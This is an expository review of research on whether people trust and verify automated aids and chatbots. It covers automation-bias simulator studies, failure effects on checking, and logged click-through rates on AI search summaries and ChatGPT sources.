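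In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) asked 153 people about trust and checking separately. Most were young people and students in technical subjects, and two thirds used chatbots every day. The statements they rated from 1 to 5 included "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". 37% agreed with the first and 67% with the second.

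The correlation between respondents' answers about trust and checking was .01, with a 95% confidence interval from −.15 to .17. If trust and checking were opposite ends of a single scale, the correlation should have been strongly negative. Pyae concludes that for frequent users, double-checking is a routine compatible with trust. One respondent described the chatbot as a "Teammate without judgment but you have to double check with it".

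The result is less decisive than it looks, because five people gave the same answer to every item. Someone who ticks 5 throughout appears both to trust the chatbot completely and to check everything, which pushes the correlation upwards. When Pyae removed these five people, the correlation changed from .01 to −.12, with an interval from −.28 to .04. It is still not statistically significant, but the result is not very stable if removing five people changes it this much.

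A survey of this size could also easily miss a weak correlation. Pyae calculates that the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .23 or stronger. If the true correlation were −.12, a sample of 148 would give a significant result less than a third of the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 540 people.

Pyae measured trust and checking with one item each, and acknowledges that this tends to make correlations look weaker than they are. Some of the variation in answers to a single item is noise from mood, a hasty reading or the choice between a 3 and a 4. The item's *reliability* is the share of variation that isn't noise. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two items' reliabilities gives an estimate of the underlying correlation. If both items had a reliability of .6, which is only a guess, −.12 would become −.20,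 and the lower end of the interval would go from −.28 to −.47. The survey therefore makes a very strong inverse relation between the two attitudes unlikely, but it doesn't exclude a moderate one.

Both answers are also self-reports, and some respondents may have claimed to double-check more than they do. People who tend to agree with any statement would add a positive bias, as would the five who never varied their answers. Elsewhere in the survey, respondents who trusted the chatbot more were slightly more likely to say that they ask it to rephrase answers, tell it when it is wrong and want to approve its actions. These correlations were around .2 and were not significant when Pyae used ranks instead of raw scores. They may show that people who trust a chatbot work with it more actively, or only that some people tend to choose higher numbers.

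Recorded behaviour would avoid the problem of self-report, and some researchers have compared trust with logged clicks on a chatbot's citations. Others have asked knowledge workers about their confidence and checking in particular tasks. Pyae's two main questions are about general habits, so the correlation compares people with one another and can't show whether the same user double-checks more when she doubts a particular answer. Responses to another question in the survey suggest that people do vary what they check. 68% said they always verify factual content, while 37% said they always verify creative ideas. They may trust chatbots less on facts, or factual errors may matter more to them than weak ideas.

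## What happens to checking after an automated system fails?

If trust makes people check less, a failure that lowers trust should make them check more. Suppose the dairy operator discovers a blocked pump that the controller did not report. She should trust the controller less and look at the flow gauge more often. If the controller then works for months, her trust should recover and she should look at the gauge less often. Researchers can test this in a simulator, where they decide when the system fails.

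Reichenbach and colleagues expected two opposing processes. In the first, each correct diagnosis by the aid raises trust, so people put less effort into checking the next one. If nothing goes wrong as a result, which is likely when the aid is good, they have saved effort without harm, so they check even less. Other researchers call this *learned carelessness*. In the second process, a failure lowers trust, so people check more.

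### Losing trust quickly and regaining it slowly

The evidence on trust goes back to 1992, when Lee and Moray published a study of volunteers running a simulated plant. They modelled trust as a time series, in which a person's trust at one moment depends partly on their trust a little earlier. A fault can therefore keep lowering trust after the plant is working again.

But Lee and Moray tried to explain how operators choose between manual and automatic control. They proposed that the choice depends on operators' trust in the controller and their confidence that they can run the plant themselves. An operator who distrusts a controller can take over from it instead of watching it more closely, so a slow recovery of trust doesn't show that extra checking also fades slowly.

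A related prediction, the *first-failure effect*, is that people will handle a system's first failure much worse than later ones, because until then they have only seen it work. The evidence from Merlo and colleagues, Wickens and colleagues (2000) and Rovira and colleagues (2007) is mixed. The effect is hard to study because each participant has only one first failure, and a failure during practice may already have removed the surprise.

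### Wrong diagnoses and missed alarms

Experiments with AutoCAMS, the life-support simulation that logs each reading a participant opens, recorded checking as well as errors. In a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, one group received wrong diagnoses from the aid during training, while the other was only told that the aid could fail. The first group checked diagnoses more thoroughly. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used the same design and found the same effect, but warned that such training might not prevent incomplete checking altogether.

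When the aid later gave a false diagnosis, about one in five of the 24 participants followed it. They had generally checked less than the others. Whether the training prevented this error is less clear. If five people made it and the groups were equal in size, the difference would be statistically significant only if all five were in the group without the training. The 2006 paper also had 24 participants, so the two papers probably describe the same people. If so, they don't independently confirm each other.

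Bahner and colleagues trained half their students on missed alarms, faults that the aid failed to report. The training led them to check more between faults, but not to verify diagnoses more thoroughly. During the 100-minute test, the aid handled nine faults correctly, then missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

Among students who had only heard that the aid could fail, 80% overlooked the first missed alarm, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. At the second missed alarm, the figures were 22% and 18%. This looks like a strong first-failure effect, because a single missed alarm during the test brought the first group almost level with the second. Each group had only about ten students, but the drop from 80% to 22% is very large.

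Experience of missed alarms did not help students notice the aid's wrong diagnosis. Overall, 74% of them followed it, in almost equal numbers from the two groups. The students who noticed the mistake had opened 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed the aid.

Bahner and colleagues conclude that when one function fails, operators don't necessarily doubt the whole system. They note that a similar 2006 result conflicts with Muir and Moray's finding that distrust spreads from one function to another. The findings may be compatible, because Muir and Moray asked people to rate their trust, whereas Bahner and colleagues counted clicks and errors. A student could distrust the whole aid and still put her extra effort into checks that would have caught the failures she had seen.

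Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses require different checks. A student can catch a missed alarm only by looking at the plant while nothing seems wrong, and a wrong diagnosis only by opening the readings behind an alarm that is already showing. Training that includes only one of these failures gives her no particular reason to practise the check for the other.

### How long does the extra checking last?

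In the experiment on missed alarms, the difference in clicks between the groups showed no sign of fading over the first nine faults. But the students trained and took the test on the same day, so the experiment did not measure whether the difference would last into the following week.

Reichenbach and colleagues recorded both trust and checking in 88 engineering students, divided into four groups. The diagnostic aid gave two of the groups a wrong diagnosis at the very start. The students then worked for either half an hour, with 5 correct diagnoses, or two hours, with 20, before the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end.

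In the two-hour groups, students who had seen the early failure reported much less trust, and their ratings were still low after five correct diagnoses. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the one failure. Even then, they trusted the aid less than students who had not seen it fail, whose trust had risen in the meantime.

Students who had seen the early failure checked slightly more thoroughly than the others throughout the two hours. Their checking didn't decline as their trust recovered. The other students' trust rose, but their checking didn't decline significantly either. A small decline would have been hard to detect, because everyone was told to cross-check every diagnosis and most came close to doing so.

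The table shows how many students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No early failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Early failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20% of the students without an early failure made this error, compared with fewer than 5% of those who had seen one. The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. Students without an early failure made fewer errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, but they should have made more if two hours of good advice had made them careless. Better checking can explain only part of the benefit of an early failure, since 5 of the 11 students who made the error had opened every reading they needed.

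Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) trained 45 participants for three and a half hours on a simulated plant with an automatic repair system. The system was fully reliable for some participants, misdiagnosed faults for others, and missed faults for the rest. A week later, all of them took a three-hour test in which the system failed in both ways. Those who had trained with missed faults were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. The differences in trust that the training had produced disappeared during the test.

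These findings suggest a risk in training people on only one kind of failure. Someone who has worked with a system that sometimes misses faults may learn to check when it reports nothing and to believe it whenever it reports a fault. The findings concern errors and trust, so they don't show whether extra checking lasts a week.

### Chatbot errors can go unnoticed

A failure can't lower someone's trust or make them check more if they don't notice it. An AutoCAMS participant who orders the wrong repair soon finds out, because the alarm stays red. The man who asked a chatbot about his two medicines may get a wrong answer, take the tablets, feel fine and never learn of the mistake.

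In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants had a series of conversations with either a helpful or an unhelpful AI assistant. Each time, they gave an answer, discussed it with the assistant and could then change it. People relied more on an assistant that had been helpful than on one that had not, but only if they learned after each conversation whether their updated answer was right.

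The researchers measured reliance rather than checking, but people can't adjust either in response to errors they don't know about. An operator can see a failure without checking for it when the milk stops flowing. Outside an experiment, a chatbot user often has to check an answer to discover that it is wrong, so the people who check least are likely to find the fewest errors that would give them reason to check more.

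People also may not sense that an answer is wrong while reading it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared how often people checked right and wrong AI answers. With the ordinary display, the rates did not differ significantly. When the display showed uncertainty about particular relations stated in an answer, participants clicked links for about 20% of wrong answers and 12% of right ones, and made 0.34 web searches per wrong answer compared with 0.16 per right one. This selective checking of answers that may be wrong is different from checking later answers more because an earlier one was wrong.

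*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) comes closer to testing what happens after a failure. Some participants saw answers with random citations, so a person who opened one could find that it was unrelated to the answer. The researchers compared trust ratings for the three questions before a check with those for the three after it. They expected trust to fall after someone opened a random citation, but found no significant change. They also expected people to check less as the session went on, but found no significant trend in either direction.

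An answer can be right even if its citation is irrelevant, so a participant who already knew that the answer was right might have dismissed the citation as a minor fault. Another might have opened it because she was already suspicious, and so had less trust to lose. The trend over the session doesn't show how people reacted to a bad citation, because it also includes people who opened none.

A better test would log users' checks before and after they learned that an answer was wrong, and compare them with the checks of users who learned that the same answer was right. The comparison is needed because any feedback might make people check more by reminding them that answers can be wrong.

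### What users remember

Surveys cover longer periods but depend on memory. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* surveyed 187 chatbot users, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about false answers that sounded plausible. Of these users, 49% said such answers had not changed their trust, 20% reported a slight loss and 31% a significant one. Separately, 38% said they always verify chatbot answers, 51% selectively and 11% never.

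Even together, these figures don't establish that errors made people check more, because they don't show whether the people who lost trust were the ones who verified, or whether anyone verified less before encountering an error. Some respondents apparently lost trust only when they saw the survey's example of a false answer. Some who said they always verified also admitted to relying uncritically on AI summaries.

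A few comments describe a change over time. One respondent had "started to critically question things much more", and another had gone back to ordinary web searches. The return to web searches is a change in reliance, and it may reduce checking, since a person who no longer asks the chatbot has no chatbot answers to verify.

Pyae's respondents most often named mathematical errors and invented references as reasons for double-checking. One recalled mistakes in calculus and discrete mathematics, and now always rechecks the final result or the steps of the calculation. This resembles the AutoCAMS finding that people direct their checks at the kind of failure they have experienced. But respondents also repeatedly described verification as routine, so a remembered error may explain why the habit began but not why they make each later check.

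*Alignment Debt* (2025) reports that people who faced more kinds of extra work in making AI usable were more likely to say they cross-checked its output. The researchers treat cross-checking as a way of coping with these burdens. But cross-checking could also lead people to report more burdens, because it uncovers problems and is itself extra work.

### Lost trust, a better estimate or a new skill?

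People may check more after a failure because they trust the system less. They may also have a better idea of how often it fails, or have learned how to catch its mistakes. A lower estimate of reliability is one reason to trust a system less, but a person can revise an estimate calmly and without concluding that the system is unfit for the job.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026), an analysis of how much time AI saves, contains a model in which people check less when they believe errors are rarer. The model predicts that checking time is linear in the logarithm of the error rate they expect. If each minute of checking catches half of the remaining errors, a person who doubles her estimate of the error rate should check for one minute longer, whether the estimate rose from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 20%.

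To calculate how far one failure might change such an estimate, suppose a student starts the AutoCAMS test as if she had already seen 20 diagnoses, one of them wrong. She adds each new diagnosis to this record and uses the share of wrong ones as her estimate.

| | Estimate with an early failure | Estimate with no early failure |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 in 20 (5.0%) | 1 in 20 (5.0%) |
| Just after the early failure | 2 in 21 (9.5%) | – |
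| After 5 correct diagnoses | 2 in 26 (7.7%) | 1 in 25 (4.0%) |
| After 20 correct diagnoses | 2 in 41 (4.9%) | 1 in 40 (2.5%) |

These estimates closely resemble the trust ratings that Reichenbach and colleagues collected. The failure has a large effect, about 20 correct diagnoses make up for it, and a gap between the groups remains. The estimated recovery time depends on the imaginary record at the start, so its match with the ratings is no evidence that students reasoned this way. But the calculation shows that a sharp fall in trust and a slow recovery needn't be an overreaction.

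It can also explain why the groups continued to check differently. After 20 correct diagnoses, the estimate of the student who saw the early failure is still about twice the other student's, so she still has reason to check more. It doesn't explain why neither group checked significantly less as its estimate fell. The instruction to cross-check everything may have kept checking high, or checking may have become a routine that no longer depended on what students thought of the aid.

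Learning how to check could plausibly explain the results with missed alarms. During training, students recorded the faults they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done. This gave students whose aid had missed two faults practice at recognising a fault without an alarm. They may have done better in the test partly because they knew what to look for.

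The log of clicks is consistent with this. Students who caught the first missed alarm had not checked significantly more beforehand than students who overlooked it, though with so few students, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Bahner and colleagues analysed clicks only up to the ninth fault, so we can't tell whether the unprepared students caught the second missed alarm because they had started checking more often or because they now recognised the signs.

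How often people check a chatbot and how well they check it may also have different causes. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who already trusted chatbots more were less likely to verify an answer with other sources. Knowledge of chatbots seemed to influence how people evaluated information while verifying, rather than whether they verified. If an error leads users to read sources more critically, the number of pages they open may not change.

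Researchers could separate the explanations by changing what people know without letting them experience a failure. The AutoCAMS control groups heard only that the aid might fail, so they had little basis for estimating how often it would. A new experiment could tell one group the exact failure rate, let a second group discover it through failures, and teach a third group to verify diagnoses from an aid that is always right. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) is a review that lists an experiment with a related design, in which researchers described the AI's failure patterns to some participants and measured how many errors people detected.

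If people who know the exact failure rate check as much as people who have experienced the failures, a better estimate of that rate is enough to explain the increase in checking. If the third group catches more errors without opening more readings, skill matters too. Lost trust would be the more likely explanation if people who had experienced failures checked more and reported less trust than people who knew the same failure rate, but were no better at recognising mistakes.

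## Can people check and still accept a wrong answer?

In the AutoCAMS life-support simulation, students get a perfect score for checking depth if they open every reading needed to test a diagnosis, even if they take in none of them. Manzey and colleagues found signs that some students did open readings without taking them in. Their experiment had 56 engineering students, 42 of whom had an automated aid. The aid was right 18 times in a row and then diagnosed the wrong fault. Eighteen of the 42 students ordered the repair it suggested, and 11 of those 18 had first opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong.

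The fault wasn't especially hard to diagnose, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified it correctly. The time students spent on each reading may help explain why some accepted the false diagnosis. Those who rejected it spent longer per reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who followed it went at their usual pace. Before the failure, the two groups had spent about the same time per reading.

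Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. In their view, the students kept making the clicks they had learned in training but stopped paying attention to what appeared. They compare it to *inattentional blindness*, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. People study an odd reading for longer once they notice it, so the extra seconds may be a result of noticing the contradiction. A student who misread the number would also have moved on at the usual pace.

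### What the students thought they had seen

Manzey and colleagues therefore questioned people directly in their second experiment, with 88 students, which Reichenbach and colleagues also reported. Eleven students accepted the last diagnosis, which was wrong, and five of them had checked it fully. Four of these five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, although it was much lower, and the fourth couldn't recall how two readings compared, although he had opened both. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and gave no clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings they had checked.

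If the aid had been right, the three students would have seen a standard nitrogen flow. They may never have registered the number, and later filled the gap with what the diagnosis implied. Or they may have glanced at a low number and misread it as normal because that was what they expected. The first is a lapse of attention. In the second, the students do attend to the reading, but their trust in the aid affects what they see. The recall test can't distinguish between these two explanations.

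In the two experiments together, 16 of the 29 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had made a full check. Full checks may still have helped, because probably a large majority of students made them. If 70 of the 88 students in the second experiment made a full check, for example, the five who still accepted the wrong diagnosis would be 7% of that group, while the six who accepted it after an incomplete check would be 33% of the remaining 18. In the first experiment, however, students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had not opened significantly fewer of the necessary readings than those who rejected it.

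### Pilots who remembered a fire

Pilots can also wrongly remember seeing evidence for a decision. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported a simulator study of pilots who flew airliners with electronic displays. During the simulation, a warning message announced an engine fire, but none of the other instruments confirmed it. Every pilot shut the engine down. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the pilots had been reminded of five other signs of an engine fire, and they said afterwards that the message alone would not be enough to act on. Yet 67% of them recalled at least one confirming sign that had not been there.

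A researcher who relied on interviews would have recorded many of these decisions as cross-checked. The pilots described the event afterwards, and may have added the missing sign while explaining a decision they had already made. They weren't necessarily lying, and they may not have misread anything in the cockpit. So the false memories are better evidence that people's reports of their checks are unreliable than of what the pilots looked at.

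In an earlier simulator study, *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), crews had to decide which of two engines to shut down. The automation indicated one engine, but the traditional instruments suggested that the other was in worse condition. Of the crews with an electronic checklist, 75% shut down the engine that the automation had wrongly indicated, compared with 25% of those with a paper checklist. A checklist is a record of checking, but if the computer fills in items from the aircraft's sensors, a completed list no longer shows that a pilot looked at the instruments.

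### Reliable gauges in plain view

In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment that made the contradiction easier to see. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, appears to describe the same study. On short simulated flights, eighty students kept a marker on a moving target, pressed a button as they passed points on a map, and responded when gauges went into a red zone. Half had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the monitor could be wrong, but said that the map and gauges never were.

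The monitor gave six wrong instructions, each contradicted by the map or gauges. On average, students obeyed 3.92 of these instructions, or about 65%. Of the 39 students in the analysis, one obeyed none and nine obeyed all six.

The students estimated that the monitor gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Judging by that estimate alone, a researcher would conclude that they trusted it too little, but they followed most of its wrong instructions. Students who thought it made more mistakes followed fewer of the wrong instructions (r = −.44), but this may be because catching mistakes raised their estimate of how many it made.

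The researchers didn't track the students' eyes, so the experiment doesn't show whether students failed to look at the gauges or looked and followed the monitor anyway. Skitka tried to settle this with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined that they were pilots whose computer reported a fire in the first engine, while the gauges showed that the first engine was normal and the second was failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, with different reliability figures for the computer and the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable.

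Skitka concludes that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they don't look for other evidence, not because they see it and dismiss it. The scenarios are evidence against dismissal, but they stated explicitly that the gauges disagreed, so the students didn't have to notice this themselves. In a simulator, a person can miss the disagreement by not looking at the gauge or by looking at it without taking it in, and the scenarios can't distinguish the two.

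People may also obey a warning because acting on it seems safer than ignoring it, which has little to do with trust in automation. In a version of the experiment set in a nuclear power plant, students tended to side with either the computer or the gauges, whichever called for an emergency shutdown. The tendency was strongest when ignoring a real fault could have released radioactivity. The monitor in the flight simulation and the fire warning in the pilots' simulator also always called for action. Some people who obeyed may have doubted the warning but preferred to act on it, as the DC-9 crew at Denver did.

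### When an instruction to verify isn't enough

In a further experiment, Skitka tested whether instructions could prevent these errors. The 144 students flew alone or in pairs. One group was told that they could check the monitor against the map and gauges, and a second group was told that they must. A third group was told that they must check, and also learned about the errors people typically make with automated aids. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the monitor.

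Students who knew they could check obeyed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions on average. Those ordered to check obeyed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer, and those who had learned about the errors obeyed 2.59. The word "Verify" made no difference, and neither did a second crew member who shared responsibility for watching the displays. In this experiment, requiring two people to check may have led to few extra looks, or to extra looks without much scrutiny, though many organisations would count it as strong protection against error.

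### Does looking matter at all?

In *Effects of Display Superimposition on Monitoring of Automation* (1997), Duley, Westerman and colleagues tried to separate looking from noticing by laying the display that the automation was monitoring over the one people used for a manual task. People still missed automation failures, although they no longer had to look away from the manual task to see them. The result supports the idea that people can look at a display without paying attention to it. However, a person may look at the right part of the screen without looking directly at the relevant gauge.

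Manzey and colleagues cite a similar finding from a 2007 study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, who tracked the eyes of pilots in a flight simulator. Some pilots looked at the indicator showing the automation's mode and were still mistaken about the mode.

Metzger and Parasuraman, on the other hand, found in 2005 that air traffic controllers who missed a conflict between two aircraft had looked at the radar display less than those who caught it. The controllers had an automated aid that warned them when aircraft were on course to come too close together, but it failed to report this conflict. The AutoCAMS experiment on missed alarms had a similar result for wrong diagnoses.

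In the fire-warning study, too, Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. They found this only when analysing the data afterwards, so it needs confirming. Still, nobody can notice a contradiction on a display without looking at it, so it would be surprising if looking made no difference. Researchers can reasonably treat a failure to look as a warning sign, but looking is much weaker evidence that someone has examined the system's output.

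### Inattention, confirmation and lack of skill

A person who checks and still accepts a wrong answer may have opened the information without taking it in, read it as confirming the answer, or lacked the skill to see the contradiction. These explanations have different implications for measuring trust.

Suppose the dairy operator has to open the flow reading before she accepts each new rate that the controller proposes. After a few hundred correct rates, she opens the reading, waits a second and accepts. Her checking rate is 100%, but only because the rule requires it. She may trust the controller so much that she no longer expects to learn anything from the reading, or she may have no particular opinion of the controller and just be distracted. Occasionally asking her what the reading was would show that she isn't taking it in, but not why.

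If she reads the number and takes it as confirmation, a high checking rate may conceal strong trust. This needn't be irrational. Suppose she believes that the controller is right 98% of the time and that she misreads a gauge 5% of the time. The gauge seems to contradict the controller. There are two explanations:

- The controller is wrong and she read the gauge correctly: 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019.
- The controller is right and she misread the gauge: 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049.

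The probability that the controller is wrong is therefore 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.049), or about 28%, so she has good reason to doubt her own reading. If she had believed that the controller was right only 80% of the time, the same reading would have made her about 83% sure that the controller was wrong. Two operators can therefore make identical checks and reach opposite conclusions because one trusts the controller more than the other does.

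She should still look again, though. If the gauge still disagrees, the probability that the controller is wrong rises from 28% to 88%, provided that a second misreading is no more likely than the first. The students who rejected the false AutoCAMS diagnosis may have spent longer on each reading for this reason. To detect this use of trust, a researcher has to record both whether people opened a reading and what they did after it contradicted the automation.

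People who lack the skill to spot an error may check a great deal, distrust the system and still accept its wrong answer. The man with the two medicines might open the source, read a table of drug interactions and fail to see that one row describes his own case. His acceptance would show little about his trust in the chatbot, because he looked for a reason to reject the answer but couldn't recognise it. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that how people use a computer's help also depends on their skills, the case and the computer's design, even though complacency often seems the natural explanation for such errors.

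Modern displays can make that skill harder to acquire. Mosier (2009) argues in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that the intuitive methods pilots use in the physical world do not work in the electronic world of the cockpit. A pilot can see through the window that the runway is to the left, but to check that the automation is doing the right thing, she may have to work out whether several numbers and settings are consistent with each other, even though each one looks normal by itself.

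Researchers can test whether errors come from a lack of skill by giving similar people the same case without the automated advice. In the AutoCAMS control group, 13 of 14 diagnoses were correct, so lack of skill is unlikely to explain most of the errors in that study. The comparison is harder for chatbot users, because many people ask a chatbot when they can't find or judge the answer themselves.

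### Checking AI with more AI

Chatbot users can now ask a second AI tool to check a chatbot's answer. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 22 people check statistical claims in an article about the film industry. A browser extension gave them an automatic AI check, an AI chat, a table of the underlying data and a tool for drawing charts. Of the six claims the researchers had planted in the article, three were true, two were misleading and one could not be settled from the data.

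By most measures these people checked thoroughly. They used 3.7 of the four tools on average, and their mean confidence in their verdicts was 6.35 out of 7. They judged 71% of the claims they ruled on to be true, and seven of the 22 didn't call any claim misleading. Those seven may not have accepted a misleading claim, since participants chose which claims to check and could call a claim unverifiable. But their use of several tools and their high confidence don't show that they would have caught one.

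Ten participants stopped checking when several tools agreed. One said of switching between tools, "It's not abandoning, it's more about reinforcing the claim". Agreement between the automatic check and the chat is weaker evidence than it seems, because both are AI systems working from the same data and may make the same mistake. Consulting both is logged as two checks, but a person may do so because she trusts AI. Drawing a chart from the data herself is a more independent test, and people did this 55 times after the automatic check had finished.

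Drawing a chart also takes skill. One participant found it "too much of a mental task" and avoided the chart tool entirely. Nguyen-Truong and colleagues report that people who struggled with charts had to rely on AI tools they trusted less.

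## How often do users of chatbots and AI search open the sources?

In everyday use, people rarely open the sources behind an answer from a chatbot or search engine. Unlike the 22 people who checked claims about the film industry, they have not agreed to spend a session checking. Researchers who recorded browsing found that people opened sources after roughly 1 in 100 answers. In a British survey, however, about a quarter of ChatGPT users said they would click on a link. Much of the difference may arise because the first figure is a share of answers and the second is a share of people.

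### Clicks on Google's summaries

Since 2024, Google has shown an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, at the top of many search results pages, with links to some of its sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) describes what 900 US adults did when they saw one. They had installed an app that recorded the web pages they visited in March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 18% produced a summary.

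| What people did next | Pages with a summary | Pages without a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

After most of the other visits, people went to another Google page or to a site that the search page had not listed.

The app recorded only addresses and times, so Pew had to infer the clicks. It reran every search in April and counted a click if the next page someone visited matched a link in the search results or one of the first three sources in the summary. Google may have shown different links in March, and Pew could have missed clicks on a fourth source. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), who analysed the same records in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, point out that a phone may show no sources until the user taps "Show more".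 Pew Research Center (2025) had explained in an earlier report that the data cover only web browsers on devices people registered, so they leave out apps and may leave out work computers.

The 1% of visits in which people clicked a link in the AI summary is the clearest evidence of people opening its sources. The 8% in which they clicked an ordinary result is ambiguous, because a person may open a result to check the summary or may scroll past the summary without reading it. So between 1% and 9% of visits led directly to a click that could have been a check. The 15% isn't a checking rate, because those pages had no AI answer to check. The gap between 15% and 8% may only mean that people who found their answer in the summary no longer needed to visit a website.

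### Why random assignment matters

Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of searches than for others. In Pew's data, 60% of searches that began with a question word produced one, compared with 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of her bank wants to reach its website and will click whatever else is on the page, while someone who asks how many grams are in an ounce just wants a number. Pages with summaries might therefore get fewer clicks even if nobody read the summaries.

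The gap remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and grammar of each search and for each person's general tendency to click. But two searches of the same length and grammar can still have different purposes, and the researchers don't claim that the summaries caused the gap.

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) randomly assigned US participants to search Google with or without its AI summaries. In early 2026, participants installed a Chrome extension and kept it for two weeks. For 396 people, Google looked as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every summary and moved the other results up to fill the space. Because assignment was random, both groups should have searched for much the same things. The extension also recorded which searches would have produced a summary, so Agarwal and Sen could compare those searches between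 the groups.

| Searches for which Google had a summary | Summary shown | Summary removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without any such click | 72% | 54% |

The summaries reduced clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches without a click by 33%, or 18 percentage points. When Google had no summary to show, the two groups clicked about equally often, which supports the conclusion that the summaries caused the difference. Agarwal and Sen later revised these estimates slightly, to 39.8% and 34.5%. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites a second randomised experiment that also found a drop of about 40%, and reports that summaries appeared on about 40% of US Google searches by mid-2026.

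The drop occurred only when the summary was at the top of the page, where people made 0.32 clicks per search with the summary and 0.60 without it. When the summary was further down, removing it made no difference. This suggests that layout can affect clicking, although Google chooses the position, so the searches may have differed too.

Stated trust barely differed between the groups. After the two weeks, people who had seen summaries rated their trust in AI-generated information at 3.3 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for people who had not seen them. A researcher who used clicks to measure trust would have inferred a large difference. However, people who had reported high trust at the start clicked somewhat less than others when they saw summaries.

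In this experiment, 28% of searches with a summary led to a click on an outside site, compared with about 9% of visits in Pew's study. Agarwal and Sen studied active desktop users and counted every click from the results page. Pew counted only the page a person visited next, and treated each return to a search page as a new visit. Both studies found few clicks on the summaries' own sources. Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the summaries drew about 8% of all clicks. If they mean 8% of the 0.38 clicks per search, people opened a cited source about 3 times in every 100 searches with a summary.

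### Clicks in AI Mode and ChatGPT

Agarwal and Sen sent a third group, of 295 people, to Google's AI Mode, a chatbot that replaces the usual page of results. Over all searches, this group made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the group with ordinary Google, and 70% of its searches led to no outside site, compared with 60%. This comparison is weaker than the one between the first two groups, because many people in AI Mode uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, and those who stayed may have liked chatbots more. Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search, so clicks per question were probably even lower.

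Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, tracked ChatGPT use on US desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. They counted a *session* each time a household opened a conversation or returned to it after more than an hour. People went from ChatGPT to an outside site in 5.4% of 409,133 sessions, whereas 31.1% of Google searches led to one. For July 2025, they could also count individual messages, and 1.3% of the 184,030 messages from logged-in users led to an outside visit.

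These rates are low partly because ChatGPT answers many messages without searching the web, and those answers often have no sources to open. If a fifth of messages had produced links, for example, a rate of 1.3% across all messages would be 6.5% across those with links. The monthly share of sessions with an outside visit rose from about 2.6% to a peak of nearly 6.7% during the study, while OpenAI was extending web search to more users. It may have risen further since. Shi and colleagues note that in November 2026 OpenAI said ChatGPT's search volume was a fifth of Google's.

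People click more often when they want the source itself. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) reports that users of a tool for finding scientific papers clicked a link in at least 15% of the tool's reports.

### What people say they do

In July 2026, the UK's Association of Online Publishers released a study that included an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode. The publishers depend on visits to their sites, so they had an interest in showing that few people click, but these stated rates are still far higher than the recorded ones.

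| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Visits to pages with a Google summary that led to a cited source, recorded by Pew Research Center | 1% |
| ChatGPT messages that led to an outside site, recorded by Shi and colleagues | 1.3% |
| ChatGPT sessions with a visit to an outside site, recorded by Shi and colleagues | 5.4% |
| Households that went from ChatGPT to an outside site at least once in ten months, recorded by Shi and colleagues | 25.6% |
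| ChatGPT users who say they would click a media link, reported by Reeves | 26% |

The last two rows are almost equal, although one comes from logs and the other from a questionnaire. This is partly luck, since the studies covered different countries and a household may contain several people. But both rows show shares of people or households, while the first three show shares of occasions.

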